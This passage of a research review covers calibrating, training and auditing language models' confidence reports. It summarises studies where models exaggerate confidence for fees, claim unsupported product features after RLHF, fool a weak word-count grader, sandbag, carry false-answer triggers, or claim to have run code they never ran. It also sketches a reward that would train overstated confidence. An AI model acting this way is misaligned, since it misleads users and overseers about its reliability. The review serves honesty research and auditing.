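A general skill should also work when the model is asked about its confidence in a different way. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

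Training on numbers partly carried over to new subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions, from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones and from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. But its ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18, so the ranking again improved while calibration got worse. Average accuracy across the training subjects barely changed, although the training examples included the model's most common answers.

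Training on numerical confidence did not reliably improve comparisons, or the reverse. If both tasks used one internal estimate and training had improved that estimate, both should have improved. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines. Training may instead have mostly improved how the model turns an existing estimate into a number or a choice. Training on both tasks together gave better numerical confidence on new subjects than training on numbers alone, with AUROCs of 0.79 on medical questions and 0.66 on legal ones. In Llama, though, joint training produced worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

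Agents take many actions to complete a task, so they have to predict an outcome that is still several steps away. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on simulated household tasks, rewarding it for succeeding and for stating accurate confidence at each step. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while the success rate stayed close to 20%.

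Much of that fall in ECE came from the agent reporting lower confidence overall. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always reporting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Ranking also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

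Hathidara then measured separately the two abilities that this AUROC combines. The trained agents were better at recognizing which tasks they were likely to fail, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second environment, a text adventure game, training did make the agent better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps. The agent's success rate there also rose from 15% to 26%, so its behavior had changed along with its confidence.

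A user's reply can change both a model's answer and its confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on multi-turn calibration, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question and then received a message urging it to reconsider. The model changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On TriviaQA, the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where token confidence rose, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

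The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's activations, using examples from each turn. On TriviaQA, this estimator had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on the first turn and 0.02 on the second, after the user's challenge, so the activations still contained enough information for good calibration. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to state its confidence in single answers would stay calibrated when a user pushes back.

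## What an honest uncertainty report should match

Training a model's stated confidence requires a target, and different targets produce different kinds of report. A calibrated report matches how often the model's answers are right. A faithful report matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is accurate. An honest report is not meant to mislead. These properties often occur together, but a report can have any one of them without the other two.

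### Calibrated, faithful and honest

Suppose Model C from the first section still has internal estimates of 90% on 60 questions and 40% on the other 40, but reports 70% on all of them because the user only accepts answers with a confidence of at least 60%. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, because it is right 70% of the time. But they are not faithful, because they hide the difference between its estimates, and they are not honest, because they are meant to hide it.

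Suppose 95% of a model's sampled answers agree, but its prompt contains a record showing that such answers are right only 70% of the time. If the model reports 95% confidence to win the user's trust, the report is faithful to its sampling agreement but neither calibrated nor honest. Researchers usually measure internal uncertainty by sampling agreement or token probabilities, which need not reflect everything the model could infer from its prompt. By sampling agreement, the model therefore counts as 95% sure, though one could argue that the record should make it count as 70% sure.

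A report can also be honest but wrong by both other standards. A model might write "90%" after every answer just because its training examples did, even if it is right only half the time and only 60% of its samples agree. Copying like this is probably the simplest explanation for much of the overconfidence in today's models.

Evidence that a model intends to mislead has to come from something other than its stated confidence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a misleading output strategic only if there is evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects the output for that reason. The same misleading "95%" could be strategic or a side effect of training, so a calibration test can't show whether a report is honest.

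The word "confidence" is ambiguous too. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked three models how likely an answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it ("commitment"). When the prompt asked for a false answer, average belief in the deceptive answers was 5% to 12%, while average commitment was 21% to 52%. Telling Qwen3-32B to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment from 44% to 85% on one benchmark, while its belief stayed below 10%. The question "How confident are you?" could elicit either judgment, so a training prompt should ask how likely the answer is to be correct.

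### Correctness or token probability as the target

Most confidence training uses correctness labels. Guo and colleagues, for example, used the same reward as RLCR, which is highest on average when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true chance $a$ of being right. This reward favors a calibrated report regardless of the model's internal uncertainty. The report may still become more faithful, because internal uncertainty is often the best available clue to correctness. But if a model is consistently wrong on a recognizable type of question, it can learn to report low confidence there even though its sampled answers all agree.

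Two rewards with the same best report can still favor different mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes a family of rewards with the expected value

$$E(c,a) = \frac{(ak+1)\ln(ck+1) - ck}{(k+1)\ln(k+1) - k},$$

where $k$ is a positive number. The maximum is at $c = a$ for every $k$. With $k = 9$ and a true chance of 50%, though, reporting 90% loses 0.06 compared with the best report, and reporting 10% loses 0.16. A model that could state only those two numbers would do better to say 90%, while the Brier score would favor neither. Because models often use only a handful of confidence values, such a bias could matter in practice.

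In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) trained a model's stated confidence to match the token probability of its chosen option, whether or not that option was correct. They made two copies of each reply, replaced the stated confidence in one with the token probability, and used DPO to train the model to prefer that copy.

| Model | Average gap between stated and token confidence, before → after | Rank correlation, before → after | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, before → after |
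|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 → 5.0 points | 0.34 → 0.42 | 59.7% → 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 48.9 points | 0.19 → 0.13 | 32.8% → 21.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 → 44.0 points | 0.28 → 0.23 | 29.7% → 37.8% |

The method worked only on Gemma, where both kinds of confidence were already mostly above 90%, so training may just have strengthened that tendency. The changes in accuracy are more surprising, because the two copies are identical up to the confidence number. Everything before the number cancels out of the DPO loss, so only the number and any text after it can provide a training signal. Mistral's accuracy still fell by 12 points and Llama's rose by 8. Changes in how well the models followed the answer format may explain part of this.

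### Sampling agreement as the target

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give faithful reports. The model states a confidence $c_i$ for each sentence of its response, and the consistency of its sampled responses provides an estimate $g_i$ of its internal confidence. The response's faithfulness $F$ is the share of sentences for which $c_i$ and $g_i$ are close. The model also predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction $\hat F$ is

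$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$, so an accurate self-assessment can double that part. The reward also has terms for correct answers, calibration and format.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the same training without the self-assessment factor. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83, but scored 0.51 when trained without the factor. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to elicit faithful reports.

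Greater faithfulness didn't always come with more accurate internal confidence. In Llama, adding the self-assessment factor worsened the Brier score of the internal confidence from 0.20 to 0.26. Llama was right 41% of the time, so a constant confidence of 41% would have scored better, at 0.24. In Qwen, the factor improved the score from 0.26 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues regard some trade-off between faithfulness and calibration as inherent.

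Training can also change sampling agreement. If a model reports 90% confidence but only 60% of its samples agree, it can become faithful by lowering the report or by giving the same answer more often. The other reward terms discourage the second option, but the answers still changed, and Llama's accuracy rose by 10 points. When the researchers picked Qwen's training questions at random instead of using the model's self-assessments, its faithfulness score still reached 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. That run's low Brier score of 0.18 is no better than the model would get by reporting 23% confidence on every question.

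Other methods combine internal uncertainty with correctness. Steyvers and colleagues group questions by how often the model's sampled answers agree, then set each question's confidence target to its group's average accuracy, plus a little noise. CogAlign, the method Li, He and colleagues present in *From Sampling to Cognition*, starts from the share of sampled answers that are right and adjusts it according to how varied the wrong answers are. If every answer is wrong, CogAlign sets a higher target when the model repeats the same mistake.

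The table compares the targets for three questions, assuming answers are right 80% of the time at full agreement, 60% at 70% agreement and 5% at 10% agreement.

| Ten sampled answers | Correctness of the most common answer | Sampling agreement | Accuracy at that level of agreement | CogAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0% | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
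| Seven right, three with the same wrong answer | 100% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The targets differ most when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A user deciding whether to rely on that answer needs a low confidence score, but a developer studying the model may prefer a score of 100%, because it faithfully shows that the model makes the mistake consistently.

CogAlign's 25% is a compromise that is closer to correctness. In Llama 3 8B, CogAlign lowered the average ECE on two question sets from 0.265 to 0.075, compared with 0.102 for training on the share of right answers alone. Accuracy changed by less than half a point. CogAlign's target requires an answer key, although it is described as a measure of internal confidence.

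### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method for reports about behavior. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A second reward model scores only the confession's honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

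In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure appears to include cases where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed would be higher.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Trying to fool the grader is the better strategy for the answer. But if a lie in the confession would work half the time, and pointing to the trick would convince the confession's judge more often than that, admitting the trick is the better strategy for the confession.

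An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required word count after each sentence, whatever the real count was. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all its failures.

Confession training, like DCPO, rewards the answer and the report separately. In both methods, the same weights produce the answer and the report, so training the report could still change the answer. Neither method can make a model report a mistake it has no sign of having made. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from genuine confusion. Similarly, models trained to predict their own accuracy miss errors that they make consistently.

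Confessions and confidence reports differ, however, in the evidence a model can give for them. A model can support a confession by pointing to the line of code that cheats, and a judge can check that line without knowing the correct solution. The model can't offer comparable evidence that its chance of being right is 70% rather than 90%. Training a confidence number therefore requires correctness labels or repeated samples, while confession training doesn't need an answer key.

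It is also unclear how much honesty confession training adds. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run and found little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said plainly that it had failed an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Its confessions may have become more thorough rather than more honest. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, such admissions became less common. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a high score.

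*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while it reports, so training the adapter can't change the answers. A developer could train confidence the same way, and the report would come from inside the model rather than from a separate classifier.

### The argument from separability

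If confidence can be trained separately from answers, it seems to follow that honesty is cheap to train, and so is dishonesty. The argument has four premises:

1. Training can change a model's confidence reports while its answers stay the same.
2. If the answers stay the same, the model has lost little ability.
3. Training can reward honest reports in particular.
4. The same training would also work with a dishonest target.

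The Rewarding Doubt results support the first premise for short factual answers. The evidence is much weaker for long solutions, where training Qwen3-8B on its confidence tokens alone made it much less accurate. A separate adapter makes the first premise true by design, but only if the software turns the adapter on and off at the right times.

The second premise takes too narrow a view of ability, because a model also has to decide when to answer, when to check its work and when to look something up. The steering experiments suggest that a model trained to report lower confidence might decline tasks it could do.

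The weakest premise is that training can reward honesty specifically. Scoring confidence against correctness labels rewards calibration, and scoring it against sampled answers rewards faithfulness, but neither measures intent. A model that reports accurately only because accuracy is rewarded gets the same score as one that would report accurately anyway. The two would differ only when misreporting earned a higher reward, and ordinary confidence training includes no such cases.

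A dishonest target requires very little change to the method. A developer could replace the Brier reward $-(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with

$$-(c - 0.2 - z)^2,$$

which is highest on average at $a + 0.2$, or at 100% if $a$ is above 80%. The new reward uses the same labels and acts on the same tokens, so nothing in the mathematics protects honest reports.

Training a model to exaggerate its confidence may be easier than training it to be calibrated, because most models already state high confidence often and low confidence rarely. Reporting 95% every time also requires no information about which answers are wrong. Raising confidence only on likely mistakes does require that information, but so does reporting doubts accurately.

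The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that training can easily make a model's uncertainty reports about short answers more accurate, and could probably make them less accurate just as easily. Whether the model is honest depends on what it reports when accuracy isn't rewarded.

### A model paid to get the task

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a situation in which it doesn't. In each round, a user either does a task herself or pays an AI agent a fee to do it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence before the user decides. It earns the fee even if it fails. The user sees how well the agent does only if she delegates the task.

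Let $r$ be the value of a finished task, $e$ the cost of the user's own effort and $f$ the fee. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above

$$1 - \frac{e-f}{r}.$$

If a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it themselves takes effort worth 4, and delegating it has a fee of 1, then delegating is better when the model's chance of success is above 70%. The model is above that threshold on easy tasks and below it on hard ones, so with honest reports the user would know exactly which tasks to delegate.

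The paper proves that honest reporting by a fee-seeking agent is not an equilibrium of the two-round game, meaning that the agent could gain by changing its strategy. If the user believes every report is honest, she takes high confidence as proof that the task is easy and blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

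Reputation limits the exaggeration in some conditions. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent gives to the current fee and $1-\delta$ the weight it gives to the next one. If one failure would cost it the next fee, and it succeeds at hard tasks with probability $\rho$, then claiming high confidence on every hard task pays when

$$\delta > (1-\delta)(1-\rho).$$

Below this threshold, the agent exaggerates only sometimes. It can't stop completely, because failures would then look like bad luck again and exaggeration would carry no risk. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task.

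The proof depends on the payment rule. A proper scoring rule would tie the agent's payment to its report and the outcome, but the user in this game can't impose one. The result also covers only two rounds and certain kinds of strategy.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so a mistaken estimate couldn't explain any misreport. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If half of all tasks were easy, only 64% of high-confidence reports would be for easy tasks.

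The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In the 16 conditions where an agent should always claim high confidence, it did so on 72% of hard tasks. This seems to be because it underestimated the benefit of exaggerating, not because it was honest. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when the actual chance was 100%, and it overestimated how much a failure would hurt its reputation. It chose the report with the higher payoff, by its own estimates, 95% of the time. A model that predicted the user better would presumably exaggerate more.

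The effect persisted when the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in the game. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14.

That loss of information matters more than the higher average, because a user who knows that an agent always adds 20 points can subtract them. The researchers estimate that a user who takes the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit of delegation. Of that lost benefit, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even a user who knew the agent's strategy couldn't recover.

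However, the incentives came from a prompt. The experiment shows that a model that knows its chances accurately can misreport them when its assigned role gives it a reason to, but not that training on such payments would make a model habitually misreport in other settings.

### Training a model to please users

The closest evidence on trained misreporting concerns claims about products. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for users who each wanted a particular feature. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

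| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before → after | Said this was unknown, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The middle row is the closest to a confidence report. Before training, the model usually answered that it didn't know, and afterward it rarely did. The researchers also estimated the model's internal belief from its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it represented as true, rather than becoming worse at representing the truth. Training can therefore make a model's claims differ from its internal belief. But the claims here are the answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't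 show that a confidence number can become false while the answers stay correct.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within chance ($p = 0.38$), and accuracy barely changed, so the results don't show the collapse that the title describes. The training may have been too weak, since the model resisted wrong suggestions to begin with, and the paper doesn't report how much more often the model agreed with them afterward. The study also measured token confidence, although the reward acted on words, so the model's stated confidence could have become much less accurate without affecting the measured ECE.

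Training on answers alone can change some kinds of report but not others. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which contained a confidence report. On two other benchmarks, the model's commitment to its deceptive answers rose by about 10 points, while its stated belief in them barely changed.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B reported average beliefs of 84% and 87% in their false answers. Training may have changed what these models treat as true, which would make the reports faithful but badly calibrated. Or the models may report high belief after almost any answer they weren't told to falsify.

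None of these studies directly rewards a false confidence number while checking that the answers stay the same. The PPO run on Llama-3-8B that included confidence prompts came close, because its reward model gave higher rewards for high confidence scores, which pushed nearly every report to the top of the scale. A more direct experiment would repeat Rewarding Doubt, which trains confidence on answers that are already fixed, but make the reward highest when the stated confidence is 20 points above the true chance of being correct. If accuracy stayed the same and a probe could still recover the original estimates, the model would have learned to misreport an uncertainty that it still represented.

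## Auditing a model's confidence reports

If a developer trained a model to overstate its confidence by 20 points without changing its answers, its accuracy would not change. An auditor would have to test the confidence reports themselves to detect the overstatement. How well that works depends on whether the developer gives access to the model's outputs, its token probabilities or its weights.

### What system cards report

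Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model families and found that none came with a measure of calibration. Two cards from September 2026 include related tests, but their sections on factual errors don't compare stated confidence with accuracy either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ on average, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. Because it should answer at both 55% and 99%, a model can score well without being able to tell those chances apart.

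The same card includes MASK, which elicits a model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. MASK tests faithfulness in plain claims rather than in probabilities. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models because it more often followed system prompts that asked for false claims it considered harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors in conversations similar to those in which users had reported mistakes. In simulated coding work, an automated monitor flagged "concealed uncertainty" less often for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a monitor can catch a model that leaves out a doubt it wrote in its reasoning, but it can't determine whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

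### Outputs and an answer key

An auditor with the model's outputs and an answer key can group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's accuracy with the number. Suppose a model states 90% on $n$ answers. If it is calibrated, the share of right answers varies by chance with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 answers given at 90% confidence, the standard error is 3 points. If only 80 of them are right, the gap of 10 points is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. It takes 144 answers for a gap of 5 points to equal two standard errors.

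If the model is right on 85% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, the gap measured from 144 such answers will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting this gap 80% of the time takes about 315 answers. If the model states 90% on one question in ten, the auditor needs more than 3,000 questions to collect that many. The formula also assumes independent answers, so repeated samples on the same few questions provide much less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions.

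ECE also needs plenty of data, because it counts chance deviations as errors. If a perfectly calibrated model states about 90% confidence on 100 answers, and the auditor sorts them into ten groups of ten, the expected ECE is about 0.07 rather than zero.

Audit results can differ greatly between tasks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on five tests. On the hardest test, MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

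| Model on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | ECE, token confidence | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Adding accuracy to the ECE of stated confidence gives mean stated confidences of 85% to 98% on questions the models mostly got wrong. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token confidence, and sometimes better. An auditor who used only those four tests would have missed the worst failures.

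Pooling tasks can also make a signal look better than it is. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, raw stated confidence barely correlated with a probe's estimate (0.086). After the researchers calibrated both signals separately for each model and task, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. Most of that rise reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, so it is little evidence that a model can identify its wrong answers within a single test.

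Some replies contain no readable confidence. With one of the prompts that Karmakar and Chatterjee used, Mistral 7B gave a readable number after fewer than 5% of its answers on three of the five tests. If an auditor drops the unreadable replies, the result covers only the cases where the model followed the format. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore recommend publishing the share of readable replies for every combination of model, test and prompt.

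### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key or the scoring software marks a right answer wrong, a well-founded confidence of 95% looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Automatic scoring gave accuracies of 86% and 88%. The researchers then checked every apparent mistake by hand and found that several answers were right, including one that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with eight Grand Slam titles where the key listed ten. After these corrections, and excluding one disputed question, accuracy was 90.9% and 91.9%.

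The wrongly marked answers had lowered measured accuracy by about 4 points for DeepSeek and 3 for Claude, not much less than the 5-point gap that takes 144 answers to detect. Adding more questions from the same source would not have removed this error. The correction may also be one-sided, because the researchers didn't recheck the answers the software had accepted.

Software errors can be much larger. Karmakar and Chatterjee found one in their own audit after telling the models to reason before answering four-option science questions. Their scoring software marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line started with the right letter, so it marked most reasoned answers wrong and put accuracy between 10% and 20%. Software that searched for the final answer scored the same replies at 71% to 85%. Under the first scores, a model that reasonably stated 80% confidence would have seemed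 overconfident by 60 to 70 points.

### Asking for confidence in different ways

An auditor who can query the model repeatedly can check whether a confidence report depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as the probability that the answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and once as the probability that it was wrong. The confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Software that shows users only answers above that threshold would show or hide those answers depending on the wording.

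A 5-point gap measured with one prompt may therefore come from the prompt, even with thousands of questions. The gaps on MMLU-Pro are too large for the prompt to explain. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models were still overconfident, and the measurements for four of them shifted by less than 10 points.

Ghosh and colleagues made larger changes to the form of the report. They asked small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the three as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

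Low correlations were likely in any case, because the models gave nearly every answer a number of 90 or more. The decisions are more revealing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 2, and passing earned nothing, so a model should answer whenever

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0,$$

that is, when its chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90%. Either they didn't apply the scoring rule or the number didn't guide the decision. An auditor can find such contradictions without an answer key.

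A model's confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, and the models' confidence was 11 points higher for the form that the dataset treats as standard. Auditors asking about an earlier answer should therefore copy the model's own wording.

Auditors can also vary the model's incentives, much as MASK does with beliefs. They first ask for confidence in a neutral setting, then in one that rewards high confidence, as the fee does in the Confidence Game. If the confidence rises while the answers stay the same, something other than the chance of being right is affecting the report.

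### Token probabilities as a reference

Some developers also give access to token probabilities, which an auditor could use to check stated confidence. But these probabilities also depend on how they are measured. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested 20 settings, using five models on four datasets.

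| Signal | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence in the first context and worse in the second. Token confidence had almost the same ECE in both contexts, but it was usually too low after the bare question, averaging 0.149, and too high in every setting after the original prompt, averaging 0.732.

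Changing the context shifted the ECE difference between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.304 after the bare question. In 8 of the 20 settings, there was a statistically clear reversal in which signal was better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. The original prompt is the natural context for auditing a model's own answers, because the model chose them in that context. The auditor should also publish that prompt in full.

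Karmakar and Chatterjee describe another choice that papers often don't report, which is whether to calculate confidence over all tokens or only the answer letters. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives 90% probability to the word "The", 9% to the letter B and 1% to the other letters. Its confidence in B is 9% over all tokens, but 90% if the auditor counts only the letters. Both figures are called token confidence. Switching between them changed ECE by 0.11 to 0.15 on average, depending on how the researchers identified the model's answer. In one extreme case, ECE went from 0.891 to 0.066.

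### Probes and their controls

An auditor with access to the weights can train a probe on the model's activations and look for answers where the probe's estimate differs from the stated confidence. The probe may have learned which questions are generally hard, so the auditor needs a control. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, then compared them with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. At the layer where the probes first became informative, the word classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, though probes at the best layers did beat it. If a word classifier matches a probe, the probe's estimate is weak evidence about what the model represents.

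### Activation oracles

A probe estimates one quantity, chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The auditor runs the target model on a prompt and copies its activation vectors $h_k$ at the last few tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains the same number of placeholder tokens, with activations $r_k$, and the software adds the copied vectors to them:

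$$\tilde r_k = r_k + \lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}.$$

The software rescales $h_k$ to the length of the oracle's own activations to keep the input in the range the oracle was trained on. As a result, only the direction of $h_k$ comes from the target model.

An auditor could ask an oracle whether the target model expects its answer to be right. The oracle can be wrong too, so the auditor also needs to know how far to trust its reply. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this with target models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 possible words, and the oracle had to name the right one from the target model's activations. The paper compared several ways of measuring the oracle's confidence, including asking it for a number, sampling 20 answers and measuring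 their agreement, and computing the probability of each of the 20 words.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, sampling agreement | Accuracy, scoring the 20 words | AUROC, scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55% | 0.96 |

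Gemma 2 9B reported a confidence of 100 almost every time, although it was right only 22% of the time. Its stated numbers were therefore useless for checking other unreliable confidence reports.

Scoring the listed words worked best for every oracle. In free text, the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right one. A confidence audit could use the same method, because the possible replies, such as "expects to be right" and "expects to be wrong", are few and known in advance. But Torrielli and colleagues tested only hidden words. To calibrate an oracle on uncertainty, an auditor would need target models whose internal uncertainty is already known, and those are harder to build than models with a secret word.

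Anthropic uses a related tool that turns a single activation into a written description. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new strategy won "in my runs", although it had no way to run the code. The tool's descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic also found a pattern of a model leaving out a caveat that it internally treated as important. The researchers took most of these conversations from a set that monitoring had already flagged, so the examples show that such cases occur but not how often.

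### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer and a probe estimates 40%. The model may be misreporting on purpose, but the probe may also be wrong about this kind of question, or the model may contain the information without using it when it writes the number. The model may also write "90%" after nearly every answer.

Innocent mismatches between the probe and the report can easily outnumber deliberate ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are deliberate misreports. If the probe flags a mismatch in 8 of those and in 10% of the other 990, it flags 107 reports, and only about 7% of them are deliberate misreports.

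If a probe puts a model's confidence at 40% but the model reports 90%, the mismatch is a good reason to look further. If the answers are checkable, the auditor can see whether they are right closer to 40% or 90% of the time, which shows whether the probe or the report is off. If the report is off, the auditor can test whether the mismatch grows when high confidence is rewarded. A habit of writing "90%" would be the same with or without the reward, while strategic misreporting should increase with it. The reward may also have changed the model's estimate, so the auditor should check whether the probe's reading moved too.

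### Why training against a probe may spoil it

A developer who trusts a probe might be tempted to use it in training and penalize the model whenever its report $c$ differs from the probe's estimate $\hat p = w \cdot h + b$. With a squared penalty $(c-\hat p)^2$, a report of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.4, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c} = 2(c-\hat p) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \hat p} = -2(c-\hat p) = -1.$$

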